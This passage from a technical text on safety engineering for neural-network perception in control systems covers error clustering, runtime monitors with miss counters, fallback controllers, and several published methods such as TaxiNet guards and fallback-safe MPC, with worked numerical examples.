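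Retraining is harder to deal with because it can change the network's behaviour in every condition at once. A better average score doesn't show that the new version is safer. Suppose retraining halves the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but an error now continues into the next step with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. At 10 steps a second, runs of 20 or more errors would occur once every 25 minutes instead of once every four months.

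Salako and Zhao cite earlier work on carrying evidence over to a replacement system, or to a new environment, when there are grounds to believe that it is no worse than before. For a pattern limit, those grounds would have to include how errors cluster. If the model only estimates the plant's state, an engineer can get much of this evidence with little effort by running the new version on the old recordings in their original order. If the model chooses the action, old recordings aren't enough, as is also the case for robots that learn by imitation. The new version must then be tested on new drives or in a good simulator.

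Old recordings also lose value as developers reuse them. Suppose each version of an unsafe network has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If developers test 20 independently trained versions and keep any that passes, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The rule of three applies only to a version chosen before the developers saw the test results, so they need to reserve some unseen drives for the final version.

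## Enforcing a limit while the system runs

Tests can't prove that a detector will never exceed a limit such as 13 missed frames in 55, but a system can enforce a limit on the errors it detects. A monitor checks each output while the system runs and rejects any that look doubtful, and a simple fallback replaces them. A wrong output that the monitor rejects becomes a detected miss, which the system can count just as a scheduler counts missed deadlines.

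### One cycle

The plant with one number, x[k+1] = 1.5x[k] + u[k], is safe with at most three misses in any five steps if its deviation starts at 1 or less. Suppose that a network estimates this deviation from a camera image. Each step then works as follows:

1. The network produces an estimate.
2. The monitor accepts or rejects it.
3. If the monitor accepts the estimate, the controller acts on it and the counter records a hit. If the monitor rejects it, the actuator receives no command and the counter records a miss.
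4. If three of the last four steps were misses, the system leaves normal operation, and a backup controller that doesn't use the network takes over from the next step.

The table follows the plant from a deviation of 1.

| Step | Monitor | Deviation afterwards | Misses in the last four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rejects | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | rejects | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | accepts | 1.13 | 2 |
| 4 | rejects | 1.69 | 3, so the backup takes over |

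The system has to switch after step 4 because another rejection would be the fourth in five steps. With the misses in this order, a fourth would only raise the deviation to 2.53. But the counter records only the number of misses, and four in a row would push the deviation past the plant's boundary of 4.

The backup must also be ready in time. If it needs one extra step to start, and the plant gets no command during that step, the system has to switch as soon as two of the last three outputs are rejected. Normal operation then allows only one rejection in any three steps, although the plant can tolerate three in five. A car might leave normal operation by braking to a stop, which takes several seconds, so it would have to start braking well before it used up its allowed rejections.

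The system can return to normal once the backup has brought the deviation down to 1 or less. The safety proof then applies again from the beginning, and the counter can start from zero.

### Undetected errors and false alarms

Suppose the network's estimate is wrong at 2 percent of steps, and the loop runs at 10 steps a second. The monitor detects 90 percent of the errors and rejects 5 percent of correct estimates. It therefore rejects

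0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7 percent

of all estimates, and nearly three quarters of those rejections are false alarms. If errors and false alarms occur independently at each step, the system leaves normal operation about every two minutes. With no false alarms, it would do so about every 100 minutes.

The monitor also misses one error in ten, or one every 50 seconds. Making it stricter reduces missed errors but causes more false alarms.

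| Errors detected | Correct outputs rejected | Time between undetected errors | Time between switches to the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 17 seconds | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 5% | 50 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 20% | 8 minutes | 6 seconds |

None of these monitors would be much use on a road. A better network would help with both problems, but enough false alarms from a monitor would use up even a perfect network's error allowance.

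The counter records an undetected error as a hit, so it can't protect the plant from such errors. Suppose the deviation is 1 and the monitor accepts an estimate that is off by 3. The deviation rises to 3.5, which is still safe. If the monitor then rejects a correct estimate, the plant gets no command and the deviation rises to 5.25. That is outside the plant's safety boundary, but the counter has recorded only one miss.

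If the monitor catches every error above 0.5 but accepts smaller ones, three misses in five steps are no longer safe. Three misses can raise the deviation from 1 to 3.375, two accepted estimates with small errors may then lower it only to 1.59, and three more misses raise it to 5.38. The plant is still safe with at most two misses in any four steps. Two consecutive misses can then occur only after two accepted estimates, which lower any deviation within the boundary to at most 1.75, and the misses raise it to at most 3.94.

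An engineer therefore has to calculate the limit using the largest error the monitor might accept. If that error can cause a failure by itself, no limit on rejections will help.

### When the monitor fails with the model

A monitor that detects 90 percent of errors may also never detect some kinds of error. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of detecting each error, it will miss all the errors in a run of three once in 1,000 times. But if it always detects nine kinds of error and never detects a tenth, equally common kind, and each run contains only one kind, it will miss every error in one run out of ten. This could easily happen if the monitor is another network trained on the same images as the controller.

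Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, propose a monitor for a car that works differently from the main perception system. It makes two simple checks:

- It divides the surroundings into a grid and uses LiDAR to check that something occupies the place where the perception system reports an object.
- It checks that each object's motion is physically plausible, for example that a car hasn't accelerated faster than a car can.

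The grid limits how small an error the monitor can reliably detect. In Buerkle and colleagues' formula, the smallest position error the monitor is certain to detect is at least √2 times the sum of the cell width and a safety margin. With 30-centimetre cells and a 20-centimetre margin, that is 71 centimetres before allowing for sensor noise. They consider position errors of about a metre, or half the width of a lane, large enough to be dangerous, so such a grid could be fine enough.

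Persistent errors are harder for the second check to catch. If an object's reported speed suddenly jumps, the implied acceleration reveals the error. If the speed has been wrong by the same amount for some time, there is no jump, so the monitor has to detect that the object isn't moving as far as its reported speed implies.

Buerkle and colleagues accept that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of its errors. The LiDAR check is only partly independent, because heavy rain or fog can affect a camera and a LiDAR at once.

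### A guard for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied a monitor with a counter for TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The monitor, which they call a run-time guard, detects patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors, defined as estimates off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. They found these patterns by fitting decision trees to the network's behaviour on 5,554 images.

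If an image matches one of the patterns, the system discards it and reads the camera again. It aborts after a set number of failed checks in a row, ten in the published code, so it tolerates at most nine consecutive misses. The counter returns to zero whenever an image passes.

The guard passed 82.1 percent of 11,108 test images. The share of estimates in the correct band rose from 70 to 76 percent for heading and from 62.4 to 65.8 percent for distance. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the guard made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, and that it would very rarely abort. They could calculate confidence intervals only for journeys of up to four steps.

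The guard's error rates can also be roughly calculated from their tables. The guard rejected 1,143 (34 percent) of the 3,333 images in which TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong band, and 840 (11 percent) of the 7,775 in which the band was correct. This is a somewhat unfair measure, because the guard is meant to detect large errors rather than wrong bands. Still, the guard is much weaker than the monitor in the example above.

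The low chance of aborting depends on the assumption that every new reading has the same 17.9 percent chance of failing the check, whatever happened before. Under that assumption, the probability of ten failures in a row is about one in 30 million. But successive images, taken moments apart, show nearly the same stretch of taxiway in the same light. If a failed check is followed by another with probability 0.9, and the overall share of failures stays the same, the system would abort about once in 120 steps.

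The chance of failing also depends on the aircraft's heading. According to the paper's figures, the guard rejected 5 percent of images when the aircraft was heading left and 21 percent when it was aligned with the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a more precise model could use a separate probability for each state.

Repeated readings also take no time in their model, so the aircraft stays where it is until an image passes the check. A real aircraft would keep rolling. If it took ten images a second, ten failed checks would last a second, and the analysis would have to include a command for that time.

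### Monitoring the driving conditions

A monitor can also judge the conditions instead of the output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes one that uses the weather, road type, time of day and image qualities such as brightness and contrast to predict whether a detector will make a mistake. It sorts these conditions into groups and bases its predictions on learned fuzzy rules, which allow an image to belong partly to a group. Engineers can read the rules, so they can also use them to decide where the car may drive.

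The study reuses the pattern of nine plus five missed frames for a stationary car. But its tests used single images from a public driving dataset, and any missed car in the area ahead counted as dangerous, so the monitor never had to count missed frames up to nine or 14.

The same simplification affects the study's safety case, which assumes that every missed stationary car leads to a crash. The resulting bound is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about one every 2 kilometres, compared with one every 5,000 kilometres in *The missing link*. The two studies used different detectors and data, but much of the difference probably comes from ignoring the pattern of misses.

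The table gives the results for dangerous misses as shares of all test images. The last column shows the average number of frames each monitor would reject unnecessarily in a 55-frame approach.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Unnecessary rejections | Unnecessary rejections in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 43% | 24 |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 77% | 42 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% | 2 |

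The fuzzy monitor would leave most of the 13-frame allowance unused, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. The neural network caught some, but its false alarms alone would exceed the allowance three times over. The study attributes the fuzzy monitor's low score to the test conditions, since the worst ones had already been excluded, leaving little to gain. That may be true, but about 0.5 percent of the images still contained a dangerous miss that the monitor didn't catch.

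Even an accurate monitor of this kind would be hard to combine with a window limit. Poor light lasts for minutes, so the monitor would probably reject either every frame in an approach or none of them. It would be more useful for deciding when the car should slow down or hand over to a driver.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

A fallback can create a new danger, such as when a drone that loses its camera lands on a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) use model predictive control (MPC) to ensure that a safe fallback is always available. In MPC, a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

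At every step, the controller makes two plans that begin with the same command. The normal plan uses the network's estimate to carry out the task. The fallback plan uses only sensors that remain reliable if the network fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. Because both plans share the first command, the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step.

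In one simulation, a drone that had to cross a road kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a way to reach a landing place on the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after its camera failed had to crash-land on the road.

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold above which their monitor raises an alarm. To avoid treating the steps of one run as independent, they use only the first step in each calibration run at which the estimation error exceeds a set bound. The runs are independent of one another, so the method can guarantee a maximum probability of missing that first fault. Guaranteeing a maximum of 5 percent requires more than 19 runs with a fault, and guaranteeing one in 1,000 requires more than 999.

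This method was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing in rain, snow and darkness, with a network trained only on clear mornings. The test used 100 runs for calibration and another 900 for evaluation. With the permitted risk set at 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80 percent of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. The guarantee holds only if each condition is as common in service as it was during calibration.

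The system tolerates errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees at every step, but it switches to the fallback at the first detected fault and never switches back. That suits a persistent cause such as rain. For brief faults, a window limit could let the system continue after a few rejections, but the planner would then have to keep the fallback reachable until the fault ended. Sinha and colleagues leave a return to normal operation for future work.

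### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method in which a second network takes each estimate and produces a set of true states that could have led to it. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the set, without rejecting or counting outputs. If a car estimates from its camera that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, but the true distance could be as little as 20, the car brakes as if the distance were 20.

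Simulated tests of the method covered 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them. With correction, it was safe in 33 of those 45, or 73 percent, and took an average of 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set, which is an undetected error. This happened in 8.8 percent of steps on held-out data. One controller was safe in all 15 of its difficult combinations, and another in only six of 15. This suggests that some controllers cope better with the remaining errors, so an engineer could still set a limit on how often the true state may fall outside the set.

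The safety proof also requires that a command that is safe for the riskiest state be safe for less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking, since stopping for a nearer vehicle also works for one further away, but it may not hold for steering. In the plant with one number, suppose the true deviation could be anywhere from −2 to 3. The riskiest state is 3, and the correct command for it is −3. If the true deviation is −2, that command takes the plant to −6.

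### Networks that can only give permitted commands

Another approach is to build the network so that it can't produce a forbidden command. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that choose the action. The method starts from a barrier function, which is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. It uses this function and the plant's equations to calculate which commands keep the plant safe in its current state. The network's last layer then moves any other command into the permitted range.

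With the plant's boundary at 4, for example, the next deviation stays within it if

−4 − 1.5x ≤ u ≤ 4 − 1.5x

When the deviation is 3, the permitted commands range from −8.5 to −0.5. If the earlier layers produce a command of 1, the last layer changes it to −0.5, and the deviation rises to exactly 4. Every output meets the constraint, so there are no violations to count.

Zhao and colleagues tested their design on a simulated point that had to move around three obstacles. An ordinary network, trained only with a penalty for unsafe commands, broke the constraints in 2.67 percent of cases, while theirs never broke them. Because the last layer is present during training, the network can also learn to account for it. In one example, an ordinary network headed for a gap between obstacles and got stuck when a separate safety filter intervened, whereas the constrained network learned to go around.

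These constraints suit a single range of permitted commands, but sometimes the safe commands fall into separate ranges, such as those for passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) adds a second network that chooses which range to move the output into. In tests on a simple model of a moving mass, the controller stayed safe when started from any state in the sets Chung and Kousik had verified.

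These designs give a much stronger guarantee for the constraint they enforce than a monitor and counter do. But both calculate the permitted commands from the plant's state and equations, which must be known. The design by Zhao and colleagues also needs a valid barrier function and at least one permitted command in every state. The published tests are simulations.

A wrong estimate of the state can therefore invalidate the guarantee. If the true deviation is 3 but the estimate is 1, the last layer permits any command from −5.5 to 2.5. A command of 2.5 brings the true deviation to 7, even though it meets the constraint that the network calculates from the estimate.

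An engineer can allow for some error in the estimate by permitting only commands that are safe for every deviation close to it. In this plant, such a command exists as long as the estimate is off by no more than 2.67. For larger errors, the system would still need a monitor to detect them and a limit on how often they may occur.
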